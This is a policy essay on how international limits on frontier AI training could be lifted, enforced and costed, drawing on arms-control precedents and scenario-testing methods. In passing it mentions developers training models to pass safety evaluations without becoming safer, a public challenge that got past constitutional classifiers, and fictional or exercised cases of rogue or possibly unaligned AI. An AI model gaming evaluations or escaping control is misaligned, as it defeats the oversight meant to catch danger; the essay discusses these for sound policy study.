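If companies know when the limits will end, they can prepare by buying chips, building data centres and lobbying against renewal. *Pause For Thought*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the resulting "compute overhang" for a six-month pause. Because hardware would keep improving during the pause, AI could jump ahead afterwards instead of advancing gradually.

A longer limit could produce a much bigger jump. If the compute available for the largest training run kept growing fivefold a year during a five-year limit, the first run afterwards could be about 3,000 times as large as the largest run before the limit. That estimate is probably too high, since companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train with them. A cap on chip production would shrink the jump more reliably.

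A fixed end date also favours the party that most wants the limits to end, because extending them requires agreement and that party can refuse and wait for them to expire. The drafters could reverse this by making the limits continue unless the parties agree to end them, but then the date would only schedule a review.

### A safety test

PauseAI rejects a time limit and, in *Mitigating pause failures*, calls for a pause that lasts until developers can prove they can build AI safely. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed a less demanding test for companies. When a model failed an evaluation for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause, other developers would pause related work, and all would resume once adequate precautions were in place.

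The result can depend heavily on how the testers work. Finke cites a trial of constitutional classifiers, which are filters meant to stop a model from giving harmful answers. Testers spent about 3,000 hours on the system, and none found a way to get harmful answers to all ten test questions. In a public challenge, several people managed it within five days. Governments that disagreed about whether to resume could each have cited the result that supported their position.

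Developers could also train their models to pass the test without making them much safer. If the condition were an absence of AI incidents, people who want the limits to stay could cheat by causing one. Finke cites a database that counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. Even a few years without incidents would be weak evidence about the safety of the larger models that the agreement had prevented.

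Suppose the American safety institute passes a model and the Chinese institute fails it. Unless the agreement specifies whose result counts, the United States could claim to have met the condition and start training. Requiring both institutes to pass the model would prevent this but give each government a veto.

### Experts or a vote

A 2025 statement published by the Future of Life Institute, with 71,390 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". It doesn't specify which scientists must agree, what share of them, or which countries' publics must be in favor. Whoever chooses the experts and words the question will have a lot of influence over whether these conditions are judged to have been met.

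Finke considers asking a council of experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe over the next 25 years, with and without the limits. Governments might not accept the experts' judgment, because they may worry more about unemployment than the experts do, or be more willing to take risks. Governments might find it easier to let experts judge whether someone has solved a list of specific technical problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. But the list could leave out a crucial problem, so solving everything on it might not be enough.

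If lifting the limits requires a unanimous vote of governments, any one government can keep them in place. This protects against lifting the limits too early, but it can also keep them long after they are needed. A country that is behind in AI might vote to keep them because they hold back the leader. The requirement for a global AI project has a similar weakness, since any state whose membership is essential could prolong the ban by blocking the project.

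### A ceiling raised in steps

Finke expects governments to raise a compute limit gradually, which would let them learn from each step before taking the next. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the AI Futures Project's Plan A also has a limit that rises over time, with compute at most doubling each year.

If governments doubled the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP every year, the limit would reach the size of Grok 4's training run in nine years. If training also became three times as efficient each year, a legal model could match Grok 4 after about three and a half years. Governments would have to allow for this when choosing how much to raise the limit each time.

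Without strict limits on research, a deadlock favors governments that want faster progress, because they can get some of it by blocking every proposal to lower the ceiling.

*AI breakout time*, a forum post from September 2026, proposes setting the ceiling according to how long a skilled team would need to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI. The Iran nuclear deal used the same idea and aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, the post recommends a ceiling that leaves an estimated two to three years, so that the true time is probably at least one year. If someone leaked a better training method, the ceiling would come down, and companies might have to delete their best models.

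This would be demanding. The post forecasts that, at the current pace, AI will be able to fully automate its own improvement in only one to two years, so governments would have to start by restricting chips heavily or deleting models such as GPT-6. Deletion could only set the world back as far as the best models anyone can download, which the post estimates are six to eight months behind the frontier. The estimate would also be easy to dispute, because each advance in AI speeds up the next, whereas uranium enrichment proceeds at a fairly steady rate. The companies know most about how fast they could move, and they would have a reason to understate it.

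### Five years to write the conditions

Finke doesn't choose a final condition and instead recommends a procedure for finding one:

1. The limits apply for five years from the start.
2. During that time, the parties set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing them. The conditions must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society.
3. The parties decide whether to accept the proposed conditions.
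4. If they can't agree after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.

Finke's model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states committed to research on the ozone layer before they knew what to restrict. The Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion, Finke puts the limits first, and states would then use the research to decide when to relax them.

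This would let governments sign before they agree on what makes AI safe. But a party that wants to resume can reject every proposal and then refuse the extension, and the limits would end without anyone having found that resuming was safe. Finke suggests that approval by some of the parties could be enough. That would help against a small holdout, but hardly against the United States or China. Scher and colleagues also think five years might be too short, and prefer a long halt that leaders can shorten later.

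One fix would be to keep Finke's organisation and timetable but let the limits continue if the parties reject the organisation's proposals. Governments that feared being trapped would then care much more about their right to withdraw.

### How three agreements ended

Many arms-control treaties let a state leave if the state itself decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. Even without such a clause, general treaty law allows a state to withdraw after some fundamental changes of circumstances. Finke thinks one such change might be an outside country getting a realistic chance to overtake the members. The recommended procedure includes a withdrawal clause mainly because of such outsiders.

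| Agreement | Planned duration | Early exit | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months' notice, with reasons | The United States gave notice on 13 December 2001 and left on 13 June 2002 |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, plus up to five more | Three months' notice, with reasons | Russia suspended it on 21 February 2023, and it expired on 5 February 2026 |
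| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Until 18 October 2025 | Other parties could bring back UN sanctions | The United States left in 2018, and UN sanctions returned in September 2025 |

The ABM Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles. In its withdrawal notice, reprinted in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States argued that it needed missile defences because the Soviet Union no longer existed and other states and groups were seeking weapons of mass destruction. It didn't accuse Russia of cheating. A leading AI power could make the same argument about a third country's AI project. The day after the American exit, Moscow withdrew from START II, a treaty on cutting nuclear arsenals, according to Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II* (2002). The case is weaker evidence about how a rival would react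 to a resumed AI race, because missile defences take years to build and Russia still had enough missiles to deter an attack.

New START limited the long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia could deploy. The two countries extended it in 2021, two days before it was due to expire. The withdrawal article of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010) does not mention suspension, but Russia suspended the treaty. In September 2025, President Putin offered to respect the main limits for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Trump called this a "good idea" but Washington never formally replied. American officials objected that the treaty left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal, and China refused to join negotiations. In November 2026, Russia's deputy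 foreign minister still saw no basis for formal disarmament talks, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026).

So a treaty with a fixed end date can lapse even when both sides say they want limits. The lapse didn't set off an immediate race, and Russia said it would keep to the old numbers as long as the United States did. But a few months' lead in AI might matter much more than a few hundred extra warheads, which change little between countries that can already destroy each other.

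The Iran deal lifted sanctions in exchange for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Critics in the United States disliked that some limits would expire, even though Iran had accepted unprecedented inspections, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). After the United States left the deal and restored its sanctions, Iran began stepping up its programme, according to AFP's *Premature end to Iran nuclear deal after reimposed UN sanctions* (2025). Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions a month before the deal's final date, but Iran rejects those sanctions and insists that the deal expired on schedule, according to Iran International's *Iran no longer bound by 2015 nuclear deal restrictions, Araghchi tells UN* (2025).

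An AI agreement with an end date would probably attract the same criticism as the Iran nuclear deal, and its members could have the same dispute about whether they were still bound. But the Iran deal restricted one country, which had no nuclear weapons. An agreement between the United States and China would restrict both of the countries leading in AI, so if one left, the other could resume its own programme.

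An election can also lead a country to leave an agreement. The United States left the Paris climate agreement, rejoined it and later gave notice that it would leave again. A climate agreement can survive that, but if a country left an AI agreement for four years, the models it trained in that time would still exist when it came back.

### Notice periods when a race can restart in weeks

During the six months' notice of its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, the United States still couldn't run the missile tests that the treaty banned, according to CBS News' *Bush Shoots Down Missile Treaty*. But it could prepare for construction. The Arms Control Association reported that workers had begun preparing a site in Alaska in 2001, and that officials broke ground for the missile silos two days after the treaty ended. Building and equipping the silos still took much longer than the notice period.

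With AI, a state may already have finished the slow step, building data centers, when it gives notice that it will withdraw. Under the MIRI draft, a site like Colossus 2 would still be running and could exceed the training limit in about half an hour. Other countries would then have little warning beyond the notice period.

Finke recommends four months' notice, which is shorter than in most of the 86 international agreements in a study the paper cites. Finke considers a country outside the agreement that has bought enough chips to match the members and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice at once could resume training before the outsider caught up. With a year's notice, the member could not resume until eight months after the outsider's data centre opened.

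Scher and colleagues want twelve months' notice of withdrawal because they are more worried about the country that leaves. That country would have to hand over its large chip clusters during the notice period, so withdrawing wouldn't give it a legal way to race to develop AI.

Either notice period protects the other parties only if the departing state respects it. The United States lost little by waiting six months after giving notice in 2001. A state that wants a head start in AI would lose most of it by giving notice, because its rivals could prepare to resume on the same day. It might instead train models in secret or, as Russia did with New START, suspend the agreement without formally leaving.

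A stricter agreement could require a departing state to switch off its large data centres on the day it gives notice, and to let inspectors stay until it has handed over the chips. The other parties would then know within a day, rather than at the end of the year, whether the state was complying.

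## What would an agreement cost, and who would pay?

Scher and colleagues concede five costs of an agreement: lost AI capabilities, losses to industry and investors, the loss of the American lead, leaked secrets and openings for authoritarian rule. They don't put a monetary value on any of these. Other researchers have estimated some of them, and the largest is probably the loss of AI capabilities.

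### Later cures and discoveries

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most of what kills them. If it prevented every death from its first day, each year of delay would mean about 62 million more deaths.

That is an upper limit because, as Bostrom notes, many treatments developed with slightly weaker AI would still have to pass clinical trials and then spread around the world. One commenter on the forum post *the costs of caution* expects that hundreds of millions of AI researchers would greatly speed up medicine but run into diminishing returns, because a shortage of researchers is often not what holds a treatment back. Another commenter, who thought about the question while their wife was dying, still favours caution, even if people like her won't benefit.

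The loss also depends on the agreement's terms. The MIRI draft would keep existing models in use and exempt applications such as medical AI, so it would give up only what more capable general models could add. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo thinks that even AI frozen at today's level would change the world about as much as the internet did, over some 20 years. Under his team's Plan A, which slows AI without freezing it, the economy grows by about 85% a year in the early 2030s. If that is even roughly right, people would be worse off than after a race that went well, but no worse off than today.

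Delay harms some people much more than others. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose if it goes wrong. Healthy and comfortable people can wait more easily.

### Investors, chipmakers and the American lead

The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay in opening a 100-megawatt American data centre would cost more than $500 million over the site's lifetime, or more than 5% of its value. At that rate, a year's delay for a site the size of Colossus 2 would cost nearly $5 billion.

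The estimate is for a data centre that earns nothing for a year. Under the MIRI draft, most sites could keep serving existing models, so their owners would lose less than this each year, though the losses could continue for decades. Chipmakers might do worse, because much of their revenue comes from customers who are expanding, and the draft allows a cap on production. AI companies would save some money, since none would have to outspend the others on the next training run.

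The American lead is harder to value. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts it at perhaps eight months, and doubts both that it will last and that eight months would be enough to dominate China. If those doubts are justified, Washington would be giving up much less than it seems. But China would also have less reason to sign, as a Plan A co-author acknowledged in reply.

### Secrets, and the price of checking

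In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against a system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared it would expose their trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Governments never adopted the system. The paper recommends that AI inspections cover only the largest clusters. That would spare most companies from inspection, but it wouldn't work for the MIRI draft because its limit is only 16 chips.

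AI companies have at least as much to hide. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* acknowledges that the evidence its system collects would contain business secrets and customer data. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (nacicankaya, 2026) describes devices on the network cables that would record only message headers and fingerprints of the contents, while the operator kept the contents themselves. The operator could also put its own splitter on the device's output to see every bit that the inspectors receive. Secrets could still leak if someone hid a signal in the timing of the messages.

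These devices are cheap compared with the data centres they monitor. Nacicankaya estimates that tapping the cables that leave a data centre would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the site, and tapping the traffic inside it about 0.2–1.5%. For a $10 billion data centre, that is under $1 million and $20–150 million respectively. Kokotajlo gives similar figures of a few billion dollars for the initial hardware, then 0.1–1% on top of the cost of each new data centre. Nobody has installed such a system at scale, so these numbers could be several times too low, but checking a data centre would still cost less than leaving it idle for a year.

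Inspectors also need salaries. The IAEA has budgeted about €146 million plus $26 million for nuclear safeguards in 2026. Its member states pay fixed shares, but not always on time. The European Union's *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026) says that in June 2026 the agency had enough money to operate only until mid-August, and that more than half of its members, including some of the largest contributors, had not paid their dues. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* puts the unpaid dues for 2025 at €124.2 million, nearly a third of the total.

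Those sums are tiny next to the cost of a large data centre, but a government that wanted fewer AI inspections could get them by paying late. A fee on every new data centre, collected before it can start operating, would be harder to withhold. The owners would pay for the inspections and pass some of the cost on to their customers.

### Do chip controls need a surveillance state?

Under Plan A, nearly all AI would run in monitored data centres, where governments could physically access what people type and what the AI answers. Plan A's forecast is that almost the whole economy will depend on AI by then. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that access to AI traffic would therefore mean access to nearly everything, and compares this to giving the government every file on your computer.

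Under Plan A, part of the world's computing power would serve consumers without storing their conversations. But according to the critic, the part with a firm privacy guarantee is limited to 100,000 H100-equivalents, compared with up to 100 billion without one, so the guarantee could cover as little as one in a million. The deal has no penalty for a government that drops the guarantee, and because Plan A bans new open-weight models (those that anyone can download), people couldn't protect their privacy by running an advanced model at home.

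Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and contributed some text to Plan A, replied to such charges in July 2026 in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, customers would need permission to resell chips, and companies that train AI would have to publish basic facts about their training runs. Alexander compares this to American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which are a nuisance for doctors and pharmacies but haven't produced a dictatorship, and under which a month's supply of Xanax still costs $14. He guesses that AI chips would become a few percent more expensive, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year.

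Alexander also argues that people already live with worse intrusions. Banks report suspicious payments to the government. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police about a user who later killed eight people in Canada. In January 2026, the Trump administration required chipmakers to check the identity of their customers and their customers' customers, and hardly anyone complained. Alexander concedes one serious loss of freedom, the ban on new open-weight models, though he doubts that companies would still be giving away their best models by 2030.

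Alexander is convincing about the chips, because registering a few factories and some very large buildings doesn't require anyone to watch the public. But the critic is mainly worried about what passes through the chips, and there the comparison with medicines supports the critic. As Alexander mentions, pharmacies enter each sale of a controlled drug into a database that every doctor in the state can search. Giving two governments a permanent connection to customers' chats also goes further than letting the company read them.

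The risk that governments will misuse the monitoring equipment therefore depends largely on what it can record. If it stores readable text, they could misuse it whenever they chose. If it stores only fingerprints, as in nacicankaya's design, they would first have to replace the equipment or force companies to hand over the contents. The other country's inspectors might notice the new devices, but they might not object if their own government wanted the same thing.

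### If a few ordinary machines were enough

Alexander reassures consumers that nobody would need to inspect their laptops, because ordinary devices are so much less powerful than AI chips. He cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which is too many for anyone to assemble in secret.

That estimate depends on today's training methods. Five to ten percent of the world's devices is hundreds of millions of machines. Training would have to become about 100 million times as efficient for a handful of them to be enough. That would take 17 years if the compute needed fell by a factor of three each year, and 8 years if it fell by a factor of ten. This calculation ignores the limited memory of small machines and assumes that progress continues at its past rate, which an agreement would try to prevent.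 Even so, both timelines fall within the decades that the MIRI draft might have to last.

After that, watching data centres would no longer be enough. Scher and colleagues write that it isn't clear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and that doing so would be "certainly not morally desirable". This is one of their reasons for restricting research, which would also limit free speech. Plan A's fallback is to tax consumer hardware or redesign its chips so that they can't train AI. A redesign would put the burden on a few manufacturers, which is much better than searching homes, but it wouldn't change the billions of machines that people already own.

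In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander accepts that a deal between countries that don't trust each other becomes impossible once a dangerous model fits on a university department's hardware. He concludes that the parties should get what they want from the agreement within a few decades. His answer to the critics' objection about surveillance is a good one if the agreement ends by then, but the critics could eventually be right about an open-ended ban.

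### Who would end up with the power

*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) accepts some restrictions for safety but warns against any that reduce competition between AI companies or reserve advanced AI for "the blessed few".

The MIRI draft carries both risks. Its council starts with two governments, each with a veto over other countries' larger training runs. The draft also bans new models above 10²⁴ FLOP but leaves existing ones in use, so a newcomer could not legally train a model on the scale of today's leading ones. The companies that own those models would keep their position for years, with competition mainly from the open-weight models already in circulation.

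Scher and colleagues answer that the concentration of power would be worse without an agreement. If a private company built an ASI that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They suggest limiting abuse under their own agreement through narrow legal powers, shared control between countries and openness about how officials use those powers. Their comparison is persuasive if ASI is close, but someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting a concentration of power now to avoid one that is still hypothetical.

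Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security would push AI work into the military, where fewer people could see it and it could help someone stage a coup. An international ban without exemptions would avoid some of these risks, but he thinks it is more likely to become permanent, because development could not continue in any country.

Plan A is designed to spread power. Each country would regulate its own companies, and a research transparency rule would let any firm with enough chips build a comparable model. Countries that joined later would get a share of the computing power. Plan A projects that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries will have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. Alexander is less hopeful, because a government could adopt the ban on open-weight models without the duty to publish research. A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it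 Actually a Deal?* argues more generally that any plan that spreads power has a nearly identical version that leaves power with whoever carries it out, and that they will prefer that version.

In an earlier response to the essay, one of Plan A's authors accepted that governments could switch to a more authoritarian version, but argued that this objection applies to the other plans too. They also thought Plan A would still work without the open-weight ban and with much more private computing. That seems a good reason to drop the ban, or at least to write it so that it lapses in any country that stops publishing research. Governments could still violate such a clause, but the violation would be public.

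### How long a delay is worth its cost

A delay gives researchers time to make AI safer, but it also leaves the world exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers in the meantime. *Introducing Plan A* describes the risk from AI falling and the other risks rising until they "meet in the middle", after which more delay does harm. How soon that happens depends on how fast each risk changes.

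Suppose that launching ASI today would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that each year of safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk. Suppose also that other dangers carry a 0.5% risk of an equally bad catastrophe each year until a safe ASI ends them. The first year of waiting lowers the AI risk from 20% to 18%, while the other dangers add only about 0.4 points to the total risk, so it is worth waiting. After 14 years, the AI risk is down to about 4.6%. Another year would then remove less than half a point, which is slightly less than the other dangers would add.

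The table gives the delay with the best overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. All the inputs are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Other dangers 0.1% a year | Other dangers 0.5% a year | Other dangers 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46 years | 16 years | No delay |
| 10% | 29 years | 14 years | 2 years |
| 20% | 17 years | 10 years | 4 years |
| 50% | 7 years | 5 years | 3 years |

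The best delay is ln[p(r + b)/b]/r years, where p is the AI risk at the start, r is the rate at which it falls and b is the rate of the other risks. Fast safety progress shortens the best delay because the work is soon done. Very slow progress can also shorten it, because waiting reduces the AI risk so little.

The other dangers must include the agreement's own failure. An extra 1.5% chance each year that the agreement collapsed into a disastrous race or that a covert project got out of control would shorten the 14 years in the example to two. Better verification and enforcement therefore make a longer delay both safer and worthwhile.

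Bostrom gets much shorter delays because he counts the ordinary deaths of people now alive. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, or 1,400 with a successful superintelligence. In his simplest model, launching superintelligence at once is better than never launching it as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. By the same arithmetic, it would be acceptable to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, which few people would agree to.

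Bostrom's model with gradual safety progress is more useful. With a 20% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, his formula gives a delay of only eight months. But it assumes that 2.5% of people die each year from the start, or about 200 million a year, which is over three times the real number. With the real death rate of about 0.75%, the formula gives 11 years, or somewhat less after accounting for the ageing of today's population. Bostrom explicitly leaves out future generations, and anyone who also cares about them would wait longer still.

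He doesn't derive a policy from these models, but he suggests moving quickly until developers have a system capable of AGI, then pausing, perhaps for some months or a few years, before they deploy it fully. He expects safety to improve fastest at that point because researchers could study the actual system. If the risk starts at 20%, a year that halves it removes ten percentage points, while a year that cuts it by a twentieth removes one. But a dangerous system might already exist by then, and Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains one.

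## How can writing a scenario test a rule?

The rules of an agreement can each look sensible and still fail in combination. In Gan's model, for example, a longer pause gives safety researchers more time but also lets chips accumulate, which leaves inspectors less time to catch a cheat. Writing out, month by month, what would happen if the rules came into force is one way to look for such conflicts before governments sign.

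*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an October 2025 post by the AI Futures Project, claims that many AI proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. The project calls this test scenario scrutiny. If nobody can write such a story, that is a serious warning, but a proposal that passes may still be bad. The post compares a scenario to the blueprint that a construction firm submits with its bid, which helps the client spot unrealistic bids but doesn't entitle the firm to the contract.

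### The weaknesses a story can expose

Writing a scenario can show that a proposal lacks basic details. Anyone who writes a story about "democratic, multinational development of AGI" has to decide which countries vote, what they vote on and who controls the computers. The post calls a proposal that sounds good but doesn't answer these questions an "applause light", though it grants that some plans for multinational development do answer them. Miotti's treaty has a milder version of this problem, because it leaves states to negotiate the agency that would decide when AGI is safe to build.

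Other proposals rely on a bad analogy. Governments might plan to retrain people whose work AI takes over, because earlier waves of automation created new kinds of jobs. But in a scenario where AI does all office work, the displaced workers need manual jobs, or jobs where customers insist on a human. The writer has to ask whether there are enough of these, and how soon automated researchers will develop robots that can do the manual work too, since retraining could prepare people for jobs that are about to disappear.

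A strategy can also leave out what to do after reaching its goal. Many American strategies aim to beat China to AGI, and the post quotes the writer Gwern's response: "Then what?" Suppose the United States gets there first and China launches a crash programme that will catch up in a year. Washington could spend that year hacking Chinese AI projects, threatening air strikes, selling China a licence or simply enjoying the economic growth. These choices lead to very different worlds, and the goal of winning the race is compatible with all of them.

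Scenarios about international agreements are especially prone to unfollowed incentives, where an actor passes up an obvious gain for no stated reason. Countries that would otherwise race will probably look for ways out of a deal. The post therefore recommends asking whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done what serves it best, given what the others are doing. In the MIRI draft with a two-member council, this question quickly reveals that the accused country would veto the inspection of its own territory.

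The AI Futures Project found an inconsistency in its own work while writing a scenario. It wanted the United States and China to pause before either had AI that could program better than any human, but the team realised that a robust pause would need verification technology, much of which didn't exist. It added a crash programme for verification to an earlier year of the story, and this also changed what it wants governments to do now.

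Finally, a rule can miss the main problem. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's forecast from 2025, a fictional American company uses an AI system to speed up its research fiftyfold without knowing whether the system is aligned. A Chinese rival is two months behind. If the American company continues, it may lose control of its AI, and if it stops, it gives up the lead. A law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause has little effect on that choice. Supporters could reply that they are worried about misuse, or that the law is one part of a larger package. According to the post, these replies are fair, but supporters should still describe a future in which the law does matter and notice how far that future departs from what they expect.

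### Running the test on a small rule

The post's advice amounts to roughly six steps, though it doesn't set them out as a formal procedure. Suppose the United States and China add a rule to the incident channel they agreed on in September 2026. Under this rule, if AI agents from one country break into computers in the other, the first country's government must report it within 24 hours.

1. Fix the starting conditions: the date, who leads in AI, what equipment works and what each side knows. In this story it is 2027, the channel is open, and on a Monday an American company's agents break into a Chinese cloud provider during a test.
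2. Let every actor pursue its own interests. The company wants to avoid lawsuits. Washington doesn't want to reveal what an unreleased model can do. Beijing wants to know whether the American government ordered the attack.
3. Advance in short periods. On Thursday an engineer notices odd traffic, and the company's lawyers start a review that takes two weeks. In the meantime the Chinese provider discovers the break-in and Beijing uses the channel. Washington truthfully answers that it knows of no incident.
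4. Record where the rule is silent or breaks. It doesn't specify when the 24 hours begin. It also rewards ignorance, because a government has nothing to report while its companies are still investigating.
5. Revise the rule. Companies now have 12 hours to tell their government about suspicious activity, and the government has another 12 to tell the other side.
6. Run the story again, first from the same start and then from different ones. Companies now report everything, and hundreds of trivial alerts bury the serious ones, so the rule needs a scale of severity. In another version, an intelligence agency ordered the break-in and its government reports an accident. The rule has given a deliberate attack a cover story.

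Better wording won't fix that last problem, because the other side would need evidence such as the agents' logs. The rule about phone calls therefore has to cover verification too. Someone who read only the original sentence might not have noticed that.

A scenario can be much longer. *AI 2027* runs to about 50 pages and moves month by month towards the end, as its co-author Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026. But according to the October post, even a single page is better than nothing.

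A finished scenario may leave some of the gaps it exposes unresolved. AI Futures Project's follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, lists several. One is how to define a tradable cap on robots. Governments can cap AI chips by their performance, but robots have no obvious common unit. Another is how to limit how persuasive AI may be, which requires distinguishing between helping people learn and talking them into something.

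### What other methods find

| Method | What it is best at finding | What it easily misses |
|---|---|---|
| One detailed scenario | Gaps in the rules and conflicts between them | Futures the author didn't choose |
| A set of contrasting scenarios | Rules that work only in some conditions | How others would react to the rule |
| A tabletop exercise | Moves and misunderstandings that no author thought of | Changes that build up over years |
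| A formal model | How much a result depends on each number | Anything outside the equations |

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials five contrasting futures. The office built its first set in 2023 from five uncertain factors with two extremes each, which makes 32 combinations. Its researchers removed the implausible ones, and experts chose five of the remaining 13. The new edition has six factors, including global cooperation and a new one, the loss of jobs.

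According to the Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, departments are supposed to ask how they would meet their objectives in each scenario. The same question can test a treaty. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and developers neglect safety as they race. In "Open Frontier", AI progress slows, but AI is widely available and security measures fail to contain many of the harms. An agreement that inspected only the largest data centres would be much more useful in "Take-Off" than in "Open Frontier".

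The five scenarios leave out British policy so that departments can try out their own policies. This makes the scenarios reusable, but nobody in them reacts to a department's policy. Officials have to work out for themselves what companies and other governments would do next, which is the main focus of scenario scrutiny.

*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, also recommends testing policies against several futures. Those futures differ in, among other things, whether there is an international agreement. CFG started from nine yes-or-no questions, which have 512 possible combinations of answers. One question is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, adopt binding restrictions on AI models above some threshold. CFG discarded the combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped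 the rest into about ten storylines and revised them with 20 outside experts. The experts changed one storyline substantially. CFG had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but some feedback suggested a lasting stand-off, so the final version has both endings.

The filtering can itself contain hidden assumptions. Unless there is an international agreement, CFG rules out any future in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all others while the American lead over China is less than a year. That makes sense if the leading developer is American. Read literally, though, it also rules out futures where a Chinese developer has a one-year lead and Beijing's reasons for signing an agreement would be very different.

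Nobody can examine every combination of conditions by hand. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* describes one study whose 14 factors have more than 15 million combinations. Another study, by Hua and Belfield, tested EU competition law against variables with 486 combinations and took most of the variables one at a time. Testing variables separately can miss problems that appear only when two conditions coincide. For example, an agreement might work with slow inspections if a rival has few hidden chips, or with a larger hidden stock if inspections are fast, but it could fail if inspections are slow and the stock is large.

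Tabletop exercises replace the author's guesses with the decisions of real people. RAND, an American research organisation, has run 52 sessions of nine crisis scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven. Each session lasts two hours, so the average is about 13 players. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs of a crisis in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. Players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response. In a companion report, also in *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) explain that players must work out what the crisis means before they decide what to do.

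An author who writes both sides of a dispute knows what happened, while players in a tabletop exercise must interpret confusing evidence and may disagree about it. The AI Futures Project values its tabletop exercise partly because each player follows the incentives of a role, so the story is roughly in equilibrium. But a two-hour session is a poor way to find out whether inspectors grow careless in the fourth year of a treaty. The outcome also depends on who is playing, so it is worth running the same crisis more than once.

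Formal models are better than scenarios when the answer depends on a number. The AI Futures Project estimates that cutting research compute tenfold would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the effects of two such cuts multiply, a hundredfold cut would slow it by a factor of 12 to 64. Kokotajlo's rougher guess in the Lawfare interview, a factor of three for each tenfold change, implies a factor of only nine. A scenario has to assume one of these factors, and rules that work if the explosion is 64 times slower might fail if it is only nine times slower.

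However, a model can only vary what its author put into it. In Gan's model, inspectors' findings are always true and public. Someone writing a story or playing a game is more likely to think of a forged log, or a minister who refuses to publish what the inspectors found.

So the methods complement each other. Contrasting futures can supply the starting conditions, writing a detailed story can reveal gaps in the rules, players in a game can look for weaknesses in the revised rules, and a model can show which numbers matter most.

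### Can an author assume the politics?

A prescriptive scenario shows a recommended course of action, so it has to assume that somebody follows it. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the United States makes only good choices in Plan A, while all other countries behave as they naturally would and try to thwart the United States when that serves their interests.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman objects that a stress test can't assume the political change the policy depends on. The United States and China may both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead and who inspects whose military sites. Better monitoring doesn't settle those disagreements. Friedman thinks a credible scenario would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions that each side can reverse, and domestic laws that survive a change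 of leadership, and would reach a global deal much later, if at all.

A scenario can reasonably assume that governments sign an agreement, because whether they would sign is a separate question from whether its rules would work. But assuming their continued support would hide some of the ways the agreement could fail, because the interests that made it hard to sign don't go away. A later president may want to leave, and companies may lobby for exceptions. A fairer test would assume only the signature, and then let American politicians pursue their own interests like everyone else in the scenario.

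Kokotajlo has since told Lawfare that he might regret having almost nothing important happen in the scenario before the deal with China. Serious domestic regulation now seems to him both easier to achieve and a good way to get a deal started. He connected this with a critique by the researcher Richard Ngo, so publishing a detailed plan can expose mistakes that its writers missed.

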